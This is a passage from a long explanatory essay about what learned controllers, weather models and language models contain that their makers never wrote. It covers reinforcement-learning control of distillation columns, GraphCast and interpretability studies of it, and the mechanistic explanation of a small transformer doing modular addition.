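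The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year, through temperature changes of about 40 degrees. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used 40% less steam over that period than under manual control. ENEOS Materials then adopted the system permanently, and Control Global reports that it has been in service for more than four years.

All these figures come from the company that sells the algorithm and the company that bought it. The 40% saving covers only the steam that had been used to hold the liquid level. It is measured against people who adjusted the valves a few times an hour, so some of it may come simply from adjusting them more often. It does not show that FKDPP would beat a good predictive controller on a column that such a controller could handle. Yokogawa's accounts of what followed the maintenance shutdown also conflict slightly. Its 2023 announcement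 presents the same model's continued use as a success, while Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new and more stable version took over in April 2022.

The last of these accounts has the most useful evidence on what the makers foresaw, because it quotes people at the plant. During the 35 days, nervous operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the program, because it "could do things with the valves that they had not thought of". Another employee says it sometimes makes moves that people would never think of, and that they can learn from watching it. These are customers quoted on a supplier's website, so their praise deserves some scepticism, though the operators' phone calls are harder to explain as advertising.

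### The crude unit at Kawasaki

ENEOS Corporation, the oil company, has been running a larger system at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2024. ENEOS built it with Preferred Networks (PFN), a Japanese AI firm. The system controls an atmospheric distillation unit, which carries out the first separation of the crude oil. PFN's announcement, *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024), lists 930 sensors, 24 key factors to keep under control and 13 valves that the system adjusts at the same time. Both companies say the system is more stable and efficient than manual operation, including when the refinery switches between crude oils, but again the figures and the comparison are their own.

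The announcement doesn't describe how the companies trained the system, but their earlier work on a butadiene unit at the same site gives a good idea. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant Using AI Technology* (2021) describes software that uses the plant's past records and some simulated data to predict future sensor readings and the valve adjustments needed. In its first trial, the software ran the unit for two days with 12 valves. By January 2023 it was in continuous operation, with 363 sensors and 9 valves, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023).

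A March 2021 collection of case studies on the website of FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster management agency, lists the ENEOS and PFN system's method as supervised regression. This means fitting a formula to recorded examples, as the one-parameter model did with its single data point. Here, the formula links the plant's history to later product properties and flow rates.

In 2021 the companies said they planned to extend this system to crude units, so the Kawasaki controller very probably learned in the same way, although they may have changed the method since. If it did learn that way, it is closer to MPC than to FKDPP, because it predicts where the plant is heading and picks valve moves to prevent trouble. Its model would be far larger than one built from step tests.

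### What people still write

Engineers who train a controller write much of what surrounds the valve rule, starting with the reward, but not the rule itself. Matsubara, commenting on the Yokkaichi results, called reward design the key to reinforcement learning and said it should draw closely on what the industry knows about control. A reward has to weigh conflicting goals. Suppose it subtracts the error in the level, plus c points for every tonne of steam. One policy keeps the level within 1 point and uses 10 tonnes an hour, and another keeps it within 3 points and uses 6. The first scores better when c is 0.4 (−5 against −5.4), and the second scores better when c is 0.6 (−6.6 against −7). Whoever chooses c therefore decides which kind of controller training produces, without specifying any valve moves.

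*Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a paper on the vinyl acetate simulator, says that much of the time needed to make a learning algorithm work goes into adjusting such settings by trial and error.

People also write limits on what the policy may do, and a separate safety system that takes no notice of the policy at all. In outline, with invented numbers:

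```
move = policy(readings)              (learned)
move = limit(move, −2, 2)            (written)
valve = valve + move

on separate equipment:
if pressure > 12: shut off steam     (written)
```

At Yokkaichi, rule-based limits restricted the policy's output. The plant's existing alarms stayed on, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could also stop the program and return to ordinary control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". The FDMA case study describes a similar arrangement for the ENEOS and PFN system, and adds a requirement that the program report when the plant has moved outside the conditions the program was trained on.

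Rezabek writes that the makers of AI must imagine every "if-then-else" that might befall their programming, which nobody can do for a policy that contains no list of them. A pressure trip in the separate safety system makes this unnecessary for the hazard it covers. It acts on the pressure, whatever caused it, so the engineers do not have to know which valve moves the policy will make. However, it protects only against dangers that somebody thought to measure, and it will not detect a controller that wastes steam.

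### Why most plants still do without it

Researchers who reviewed the field in 2025 found several obstacles to using reinforcement learning in process control. A policy may need far more trial and error than a working plant can allow, and Brandner and Lucia add that detailed simulators are often too slow to supply it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also does not provide the assurances control engineers expect. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues point out that standard formulations do not guarantee that a loop is stable or that it will settle exactly on its target. An engineer can calculate that the tank is safe for any K between 0 and 2, but can rarely check a trained policy so simply.

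A third difficulty is enforcing limits. According to Brandner and Lucia, most methods in practice subtract a penalty from the reward when a limit is broken, so a policy can still break the limit whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes. Other methods enforce the limit on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. For example, a vessel that must stay below 150 degrees is not safe if it spends half its time at 130 and half at 165, even though its average is 147.5. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) also stresses the need to build safety constraints into the learning.

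Many researchers therefore use learning to adjust a conventional controller. Brandner and Lucia train a network to choose the gains of PID controllers and the settings of an operating recipe, such as how long to run a feed pump. In tests on a simulated polymer reactor, this performed almost as well as an optimal controller. Other groups let a learned policy set the schedule while an MPC system below it enforces the limits. In these hybrids, people write the rule that moves the valve and training supplies the rule's numbers, much as step tests have always done.

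### Which readings hold for which controller

| Controller | What people wrote | What came from data or trials | What the operator sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | The formula and usually the gains | Sometimes the gains, through a test on the plant | The target, and automatic or manual control |
| Model predictive | The cost, the constraints and the method of solution | Often the coefficients of the plant model | Targets and some limits |
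| Learned, as at Yokkaichi | The reward, the learning algorithm, the limits and the shutdown logic | The policy, through trial and error on a simulator | Which trained model runs, and whether it runs |

In all three, the code and operators determine the valve position. The plant's response also depends on the plant itself, as the two tanks showed.

The claim that a controller does only what people wrote into it is true of PID control, with a small reservation about gains that come from a test. For MPC, people wrote the method and the goal but only partly determined the moves, because the coefficients behind those moves came from the plant. An engineer can still explain what each coefficient means. The claim is false for the policy at Yokkaichi, because no person wrote the rule that links the readings to the two valves.

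How well people can predict a controller does not follow the same order. An engineer can predict a PID loop very well if they know the plant, but without that knowledge they may cause a flood even with a one-line formula. At Yokkaichi the staff did not anticipate some of the program's valve moves, but they knew the range the moves had to stay in and had watched six months of recommendations before they let the program act.

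The claim that operators determine what a refinery controller does is most defensible if "determine" means "command". Operators choose the target or the model, and they can take over by hand. This control depends on their noticing a problem in time, so plants also have automatic shutdown systems.

The trained policy at Yokkaichi can only move two valves within fixed limits, however inventive its moves are. People who call AI an appliance are therefore right that this controller is narrow, though their usual reason is wrong. It is narrow because of the equipment around it and the small set of moves its designers allowed, but its rule for choosing among those moves came from training.

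## What does a weather model contain that nobody wrote into it?

Weather forecasting is a cleaner test of the claim than refineries are, because two kinds of model now do the same job. Both predict the state of the atmosphere from its state at an earlier moment. People wrote the rule that a physics-based model uses to do this, whereas a learned model's rule came from training on records of past weather.

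### Written equations on a grid

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each one. Its code contains equations, many of them older than computers, for how air moves and gains or loses heat and moisture. At every time step, the program uses these equations to calculate new values for each cell.

Suppose the cells are 10 kilometres wide, the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, and each step lasts 450 seconds. In one step the air moves 4.5 kilometres, or 0.45 of a cell. If a cell is at 15 degrees and its western neighbour is at 11, a simple version of the rule gives:

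```
new temperature = 15 − 0.45 × (15 − 11) = 13.2
```

Researchers usually compare other models with the one at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of the world's forecasting models, gives the ECMWF model's grid spacing as 0.08 degrees (about 9 kilometres), with 137 vertical levels and time steps of 450 seconds. A ten-day forecast therefore takes 1,920 steps.

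Many clouds are less than a kilometre across, so this grid cannot represent them individually. Modellers write a formula for their average effect instead, and the formula needs numbers that the laws of physics don't supply. One older formula estimates how much of a cell is cloudy from its relative humidity, RH:

```
cloudy fraction = ((RH − c) / (1 − c))²
```

Here c is the humidity at which clouds begin to form somewhere in the cell. If RH is 0.9 and c is 0.8, a quarter of the cell is cloudy. If c is 0.7, 44% is. The right c depends on the size of the cells and on the rest of the model, so modellers can't look it up. They try several values and keep one that makes the results agree with observations. They treat turbulence near the ground in much the same way. A physics-based model therefore contains some numbers that come from data, like the gains that engineers get by testing a plant. But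 somebody chose each of these numbers and can explain what it does.

People who know every equation in such a model still can't foresee its forecasts. The decimal rule from earlier, which multiplies x by 1 − x and then by 4, shows why. If one person measures the starting value as 0.300 and another as 0.301, their results soon differ:

| Steps | From 0.300 | From 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
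| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |

Mathematicians call this sensitivity to small differences in starting values "chaos". The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across it in 1961, when he restarted a small weather model from a printout that gave a value as 0.506 instead of the 0.506127 the computer had been using. Within a few simulated months, the weather in the new run no longer resembled the weather in the original.

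Thermometers and satellites make much larger errors than that, and they don't cover every place. Forecasters therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting points, and call the set of runs an ensemble. ECMWF's ensemble has 50 runs. If 15 of them predict rain in Vienna on Friday, the chance of rain is about 30%.

### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, contains none of those equations. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) explain in *GraphCast* that the model takes in two snapshots of the world's weather, one for the present and one for six hours earlier. Each snapshot covers 1,038,240 grid points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has 227 numbers: five for the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and six for each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. This adds up to about 236 million numbers per snapshot.

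From these, GraphCast calculates how the weather will change over the next six hours. To look further ahead, the program feeds each forecast back in as input, so ten days take 40 steps:

```
repeat 40 times:
    next = now + network(now, earlier)
    earlier = now
    now = next
```

The network first transfers the data to a mesh of 40,962 points spread over the globe. To build the mesh, its designers started with a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners and divided every triangle into four, six times in a row. They kept the connections from every stage, so most points have only short links, while the 12 original corners also have links thousands of kilometres long. In each of 16 rounds, every point updates its numbers using the information that arrives along its links. A final stage converts the result back to the grid. The whole process takes less than a minute on one of Google's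 specialised chips.

The multipliers in these calculations are GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters. Training set them by gradient descent, the same method that moved w towards 3 in the one-parameter model. The data was 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's record of past weather, from 1979 to 2017. The objective was a weighted average of squared errors:

```
loss = average of  weight × (forecast − ERA5)²
```

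*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) gives the full formula for this loss. It is a weighted average over every grid point, variable and training date, with weights that depend on the variable, the height and the area around the point. Lam and colleagues first applied the loss to a single six-hour step, then gradually extended it to 12 steps, or three days. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips.

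The trained GraphCast model was more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's most detailed single forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and forecast time. HRES was more accurate mainly in the stratosphere, where GraphCast's designers had given errors the least weight. The designers influenced where GraphCast would be accurate by choosing these weights, but they did not choose any of its parameters.

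GraphCast can't be a lookup table of past weather. Its training data covers 39 years at four snapshots a day, or about 57,000 snapshots, which together contain some 366,000 numbers for every parameter in the model. Much of that data is repetition, because neighbouring points have similar weather, but even a single snapshot has six times as many numbers as GraphCast has parameters. To forecast well, it needed parameters that capture regularities in how weather develops.

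Samuel's defenders can reasonably reply that people did supply the physics, through the data. ECMWF made ERA5 by running a physics-based model over past decades and correcting it with observations, so the model's equations influenced every snapshot. Similarly, the controller at Yokkaichi got its chemistry from a simulator that people had written. But the weather equations describe changes over a few minutes. Nobody had written a rule that jumps six hours in one calculation, so the AI model had to learn one in training.

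### What forecasting centres run

Several national weather services have learned models of their own. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues list entries from the Chinese, Canadian, German, Japanese and US services and from ECMWF. The Canadian, Japanese and US models are based on GraphCast. Their comparison includes models still in development, but ECMWF made a learned ensemble called AIFS ENS operational in 2025, according to a newsletter item that Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) cite in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*

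Forecasters still use physics-based models. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues write that learned models cannot directly replace them yet, because learned models produce only some of the quantities forecasters need. Learned models can also break rules that nobody would think of stating, and some have forecast negative rainfall. Canada, the UK and ECMWF have tried hybrids, in which a learned model guides the forecast of large weather patterns and a physics-based model fills in the detail.

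### Looking for weather inside the network

Nobody can read GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters and find out what it has learned. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, looked instead at the numbers it computes while making a forecast. After each round, every mesh point holds 512 of these numbers, which researchers call neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can learn little from its value alone.

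In a made-up case with two neurons, desert heat might give the values (5, 0), heavy rain (0, 5) and a cyclone (3, 3). The first neuron is active in both deserts and cyclones, and the second in both rain and cyclones. Only the combination identifies a cyclone. One way to recover it is to compare the two values with three directions and keep the one that fits best:

| Neuron values | Score for (1, 0) | Score for (0, 1) | Score for (0.71, 0.71) | Best fit |
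|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | (0, 1) |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | (0.71, 0.71) |

Each score comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the last row, 4.2 times the best-fitting direction is roughly (3, 3), so one score and one direction replace two ambiguous values.

A sparse autoencoder does this on a large scale, and training finds the directions. It is a separate small network that rewrites each list of neurons as a sum of a few patterns, called features:

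```
512 neurons ≈ offset + a1 × feature 1 + a2 × feature 2 + ...
```

The version that MacMillan and Ouellette discuss most has 4,096 features, of which at most 32 can be active at once. Training adjusts the features so that the sum of the active ones reproduces the neuron values as closely as possible. To collect the training data, MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on 40 years of snapshots and recorded 2.39 billion lists of neuron values from the eighth of its 16 rounds. The data has no labels for storms, seasons or anything else.

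Many of the features were easy to recognise on a map. One was active in dry regions in the early morning, another over rainforests, and another along the belt of heavy rain near the equator. Many became more or less active with the time of day or the season.

MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the procedure on a GraphCast with random parameters and found daily and yearly cycles in its features too, because the weather data itself has them. These rhythms therefore do not show that GraphCast had learned anything. On maps, the trained network's most active features resembled weather patterns, while the untrained network's mostly marked particular parts of the globe. MacMillan and Ouellette compared the 20 most active features in each network by eye and did not score the difference.

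Two of the trained network's features tracked sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. GraphCast does not take in or predict ice extent. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers it, which is plausible because ice affects the air above it. They also warn that they have shown only a correlation. A feature that responded only to very cold air over the polar oceans would also grow and shrink with the ice. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare places where the air was equally cold with and without ice, or change the feature and see how the forecast changed.

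Other features marked points of the mesh itself and had nothing to do with the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call them spurious. They probably arise because some points have long links and others don't, so the network treats the two kinds of point differently. Nobody asked for these features either, but they come from a choice the designers made in building the mesh.

### A cyclone that researchers can turn up and down

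The evidence is better for tropical cyclones, the family of storms that includes hurricanes and typhoons. MacMillan and Ouellette took maps from 2019 to 2021 on which people had marked the cyclones, and tested how well each feature on its own could find them. They measured this with the F1 score:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Precision is the share of flagged points that had a cyclone, and recall is the share of cyclone points that the detector flagged. The best feature scored 0.48, which is what a detector gets if both shares are 48%. Points without a cyclone outnumber points with one by about 10,000 to 1, so flagging every point would score about 0.0002. The best single neuron scored 0.01. The features had an advantage because there were eight times as many of them to choose from, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

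The method did less well on other weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single neuron already scored 0.30. For blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure diverts the usual flow of weather, no feature scored above 0.1.

A feature that is active over cyclones might still play no part in forecasting them. To check, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the cyclone feature while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida, starting from 28 August 2021, when the storm was strengthening rapidly. At each of the 40 steps, they raised or lowered the feature by a fixed percentage, left everything else in that round unchanged, and let GraphCast finish its calculation. They tried changes of 5%, 10% and 50% in each direction.

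Raising the feature gave Hurricane Ida stronger winds and lower central pressure, and lowering it weakened the storm. Ida kept roughly the same path and still died out over land, except after the 50% increase, which produced a runaway storm that could not exist. The other cyclones tested responded similarly. This is much stronger evidence than the sea-ice result, because the researchers changed the feature and the forecast changed with it.

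They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around the eye of a cyclone, the pull of low pressure roughly balances the tendency of the circling air to fly outwards:

```
g × slope = v²/r + f × v
```

Here g is gravity, slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure tilts towards the eye, v is the wind speed, r is the distance from the eye, and f accounts for the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the eye, at about Ida's latitude, the surface falls about 5.5 metres per kilometre. If the wind rises by 10%, the slope has to rise by about 20%, because v is squared. A program that increased only the wind, or increased wind and pressure by the same percentage, would break this balance. GraphCast's storms stayed in balance under moderate changes to the feature.

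MacMillan and Ouellette say that the feature may represent a complete concept of a cyclone, or that later rounds of the network may have corrected a crude change. In either case, the balance came from GraphCast's trained parameters, since its code contains no equation for it.

Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, examined a smaller version of GraphCast with a simpler method. They chose a region with a known weather pattern and looked for the combination of neurons that varied most within it. One combination corresponded to troughs of low pressure and another to humidity. They call their cases preliminary, having looked at only a few dates and changed nothing inside the network. They note that a model can learn any useful relationship in its training data, "not just those programmed in". Similar methods have found features inside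 language models.

### Why learned models miss records

Early tests suggested that learned models are weak on extreme weather. In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues compared them with HRES, a physics-based model, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and concluded that HRES was better. This may be because a model trained on the past can't forecast what the past doesn't contain. The training objective could also be responsible, in which case the remedy would be a different objective.

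Suppose tomorrow has a one-in-four chance of reaching 40 degrees and will otherwise reach 32. The average is 34. A forecast of 34 has an expected squared error of 12, against 16 for a forecast of 32 and 48 for a forecast of 40. Training on squared error therefore favours 34, a temperature that will not occur. If the local record is 38, the model will not forecast a record, even though its estimate of the odds may be exactly right.

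The national models show the same effect on maps. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that by the tenth day all the learned models had too little variation in their winds at scales below about 2,000 kilometres. Germany's model, trained only on forecasts three hours ahead, kept the most detail, though its finer grid also helped. China's model, which its developers refined on forecasts up to ten days ahead, was the smoothest and had the lowest average error after the first week. The developers wrote no instruction to blur the forecasts, but they chose a score on which blurred forecasts do better.

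Whether this counts as a failure depends on how researchers keep score. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested HRES and three learned models on the weather of 2022. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the earlier comparison, is one of the authors. They counted a record whenever a place went beyond anything in the data for that month from 1979 to 2017. Their percentages for land outside Antarctica translate into these numbers for every 100 records that occurred:

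| Model | Heat: records forecast | Heat: false alarms | Wind: records forecast | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

HRES caught more records, but it also forecast many that never happened. Two learned models look worse when false alarms are counted as a share of all alarms. For wind, 68% of GraphCast's alarms and 76% of Pangu-Weather's were false, compared with 62% of HRES's.

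A test that includes only days when a record occurred doesn't count false alarms, so somebody who predicted a record every day would do very well on it. HRES generally came first on that test, which is close to the one Zhang and colleagues had used. On another test, which can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, the learned models did better at longer range. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres might reasonably prefer HRES, since opening them unnecessarily does less harm than leaving them closed in a heatwave.

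Biegert and colleagues also used a test that first corrects each model's tendency to forecast too high or too low, and most of the differences between the models shrank. The models' forecasts all contained roughly the same information about coming extremes, although Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. A learned model may therefore have a capability that its raw forecasts don't show. For example, if 39 degrees is likely when a model forecasts 36, a forecaster who knows this can still issue the warning.

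Newer learned models produce ensembles and have a different training objective, which rewards getting the whole range of possible outcomes right. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of Google's, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of heat records on land in 2022 were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. The figure was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen.

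A standard statistical correction fixed part of ECMWF's problem, reducing its misses to between 9% and 16%, about the same as the learned models'. The learned models still scored better on measures that also count false alarms. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's forecasts of records by 24%, while the correction improved them by 14%.

These results cover one year and one variable, but they are evidence against the idea that learned models cannot forecast record-breaking values at all. They also suggest that the squared-error objective, which people wrote, caused many of the misses that critics had blamed on learning from past data.

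### Storms unlike those in the training data

Weather that breaks a local record may not be new to a model. London reached about 40°C on 19 July 2022, which was unprecedented there but ordinary for a summer afternoon in Seville. A model trained on the whole globe might apply in one place what it learned in another. Sun and colleagues call this "translocation" in the title of their study of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. A storm stronger than any in the training data is a harder test, because the model would have to extrapolate from weaker ones.

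Chalumeau and colleagues say that a 2025 study of severe cyclones by Sun and colleagues, along with the work on records, raised concerns that learned models succeed only in conditions they have seen often. The team tested the newer ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones that had reached hurricane strength at some point, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025.

The researchers first measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the place where the storm went. For 2025, there were 41 cases in which enough runs from every model contained the storm. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of them, and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, did so in 78%. In the earlier years, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF's ensemble in 68% of cases. The test included only real storms, so it did not count forecasts of cyclones that never formed.

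The learned models did worse on cyclone strength. In 2025, FGN and GenCast both made peak winds too weak in the first days of a forecast, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. A plausible cause is their training data, ERA5, which also makes cyclone winds too weak. Google had also fine-tuned both models on newer ECMWF data with stronger winds, but their storms remained closer to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that a resemblance like this doesn't prove what caused it.

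In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower pressure. FGN's code doesn't state this relationship, and its objective, which scores each variable at each place separately, doesn't directly reward it. FGN's forecasts still reproduce most of it. On a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, wind and pressure scored −0.83 in FGN's storms, against −0.88 in ECMWF's data.

Rarity in the training data does not explain every failure. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 104 storms in the north-west Pacific. Pangu-Weather's position errors were 13.5% smaller than those of ECMWF's model on the 83 ordinary tracks, but 9.4% larger on the 14 tracks with a sudden turn. Xu and colleagues partly blame the small number of such storms in past data. But Pangu-Weather's errors were 32.9% smaller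 on the seven storms that moved in a loop, which are rarer still. Their other explanation, which fits these results better, is that Pangu-Weather handles large wind patterns well but blurs the inner structure of a typhoon, which matters more when the surrounding winds are weak. With only 14 sudden-turning storms and seven looping ones, neither explanation is well established.

### Which readings hold for which model

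| Reading | Physics-based model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Determined | True | True |
| Written | True, apart from some numbers fitted to observations | False for the rule that turns one state into the next |
| Foreseen | True of the general behaviour, false of particular forecasts | True of the task, false of much that the network learned in order to do it |
| Commanded | The operator supplies the starting state and decides how far ahead to run | The same |

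Reading "determine" as "command" tells us little about either kind. Forecasters choose the model, the starting data and the number of runs, but they can't dictate a forecast of sunshine, and a model that let them dictate the result would be useless for predicting the weather.

The two kinds of weather model differ most clearly if "determine" means "write into the code". In a physics-based model, a person can point to the lines of code that make a hurricane's winds balance its pressure. GraphCast has no such lines, and MacMillan and Ouellette had to train another network to find anything in it that corresponds to a hurricane.

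The two kinds of weather model differ less in what their makers could foresee. Because weather is chaotic, the people who wrote a traditional model's equations can't know next week's weather without running the program. GraphCast's makers face the same limit, and they also couldn't say beforehand which patterns training would find. They tested it on cyclones, for which they had not specifically trained it, but other people found its cyclone feature three years later. They could foresee the form of the output because they wrote that themselves. Whatever values training gave its parameters, GraphCast could only return 227 numbers for each point on the grid.

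## What can a language model do that nobody programmed?

A language model can only return a probability for each token in its vocabulary, whatever text goes in. This is much less restrictive than GraphCast's fixed output, because translations, sums and computer programs are all sequences of tokens.

### What developers write

Developers write the architecture, which sets the order of the calculations and the number of parameters in each. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between positions in the text and other layers process the information at each position. The same code would run on French, chess moves or nonsense.

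Developers also write the objective. At each position in the training text, the loss depends on the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next:

```
loss = −ln(p)
```

Suppose a web page says that "chien" is the French word for "dog". If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.1, the loss on that word is 2.30, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. A model that can translate gets a lower loss on this page, and one that can add gets a lower loss on a page of sums, even though nothing in the formula refers to translation or addition.

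Third, developers choose the data, though mostly not sentence by sentence. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 1,700 years to read that much.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a program that continues text. Developers then train it on example conversations with good answers and use reinforcement learning to make answers that score well more likely. For a maths problem, the reward can be 1 for the right final number and 0 for any other. A developer can write that reward without knowing how to solve the problem.

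GPT-3 showed how much a model can pick up from predicting the next token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes tests in which GPT-3 received an instruction alone, one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. For instance, a good continuation of "dog → chien, house → maison, bread →" is "pain". GPT-3 could do some arithmetic, unscramble words, and use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. Its parameters stayed the same throughout the tests, and only its input text changed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

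GPT-3's developers built one program that did many jobs without writing a procedure for each, and later models do far more. The developers could still favour a skill through their choice of training data. *Language Modelling Approaches to Adaptive Machine Translation* (2024) describes models that learned better from examples in the prompt after researchers deliberately mixed translated texts into their pretraining data.

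### Adding on a circle

Tests like these show that a model can do a task, but not how. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a very small transformer did its only task, addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

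The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes between 4 and 6. At first it memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%.

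By then the network was using trigonometry. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and stores the angle's cosine and sine. Two standard identities combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, and a third gives a score to each possible answer c:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

score of c  = cos(w(a+b−c))
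            = cos(w(a+b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) × sin(wc)
```

Here w is 2πk/113, where k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers go round the circle before they start again. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. On a circle, the numbers wrap round automatically.

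The method is easy to follow by hand with a modulus of 7. If k is 1, each number is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, further round than the last. To add 5 and 4, start with their angles, 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. The cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The first two identities then give:

```
cosine of the sum = (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22
sine of the sum   = (−0.97 × −0.90) + (−0.22 × −0.43) =  0.97
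```

These belong to an angle of 102.9 degrees, which is the position of the number 2. This is correct, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. In the scoring step, 5 + 4 − 2 is 7, so the angle for c = 2 is a whole number of turns and its score is cos(2πk) = 1. Every other candidate gets less:

| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
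| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency and by 1.60 with two, because a wrong answer close to the right one on the first circle is further away on the second. For 113 numbers, a single frequency would be nearly useless, since the lead would be only 0.0015.

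### How the researchers tested the explanation

A network could contain sines and cosines without using them to add, so Nanda and colleagues checked in several ways. They compared the formula with the network's 1.4 million scores (113 candidates for each pair) and found that a weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on the test pairs went down.

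They also removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they erased only the five frequencies from the layer before the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. If the network had also had another way of adding, it should have done better than that.

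This is one of the most thorough explanations of a neural network, though Nanda and colleagues point out that it took a lot of manual work on one small network with one task. Some other networks use a variant that researchers call the "pizza", which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. The average falls on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum, so the network can still get the answer from it. A single network can contain both methods.

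*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks use versions of one method, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks similarly combine partial clues from their circles, each of which leaves many answers possible. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that adds numbers given as images, so the trigonometry isn't limited to transformers that handle symbols.

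### Addition in ordinary language models

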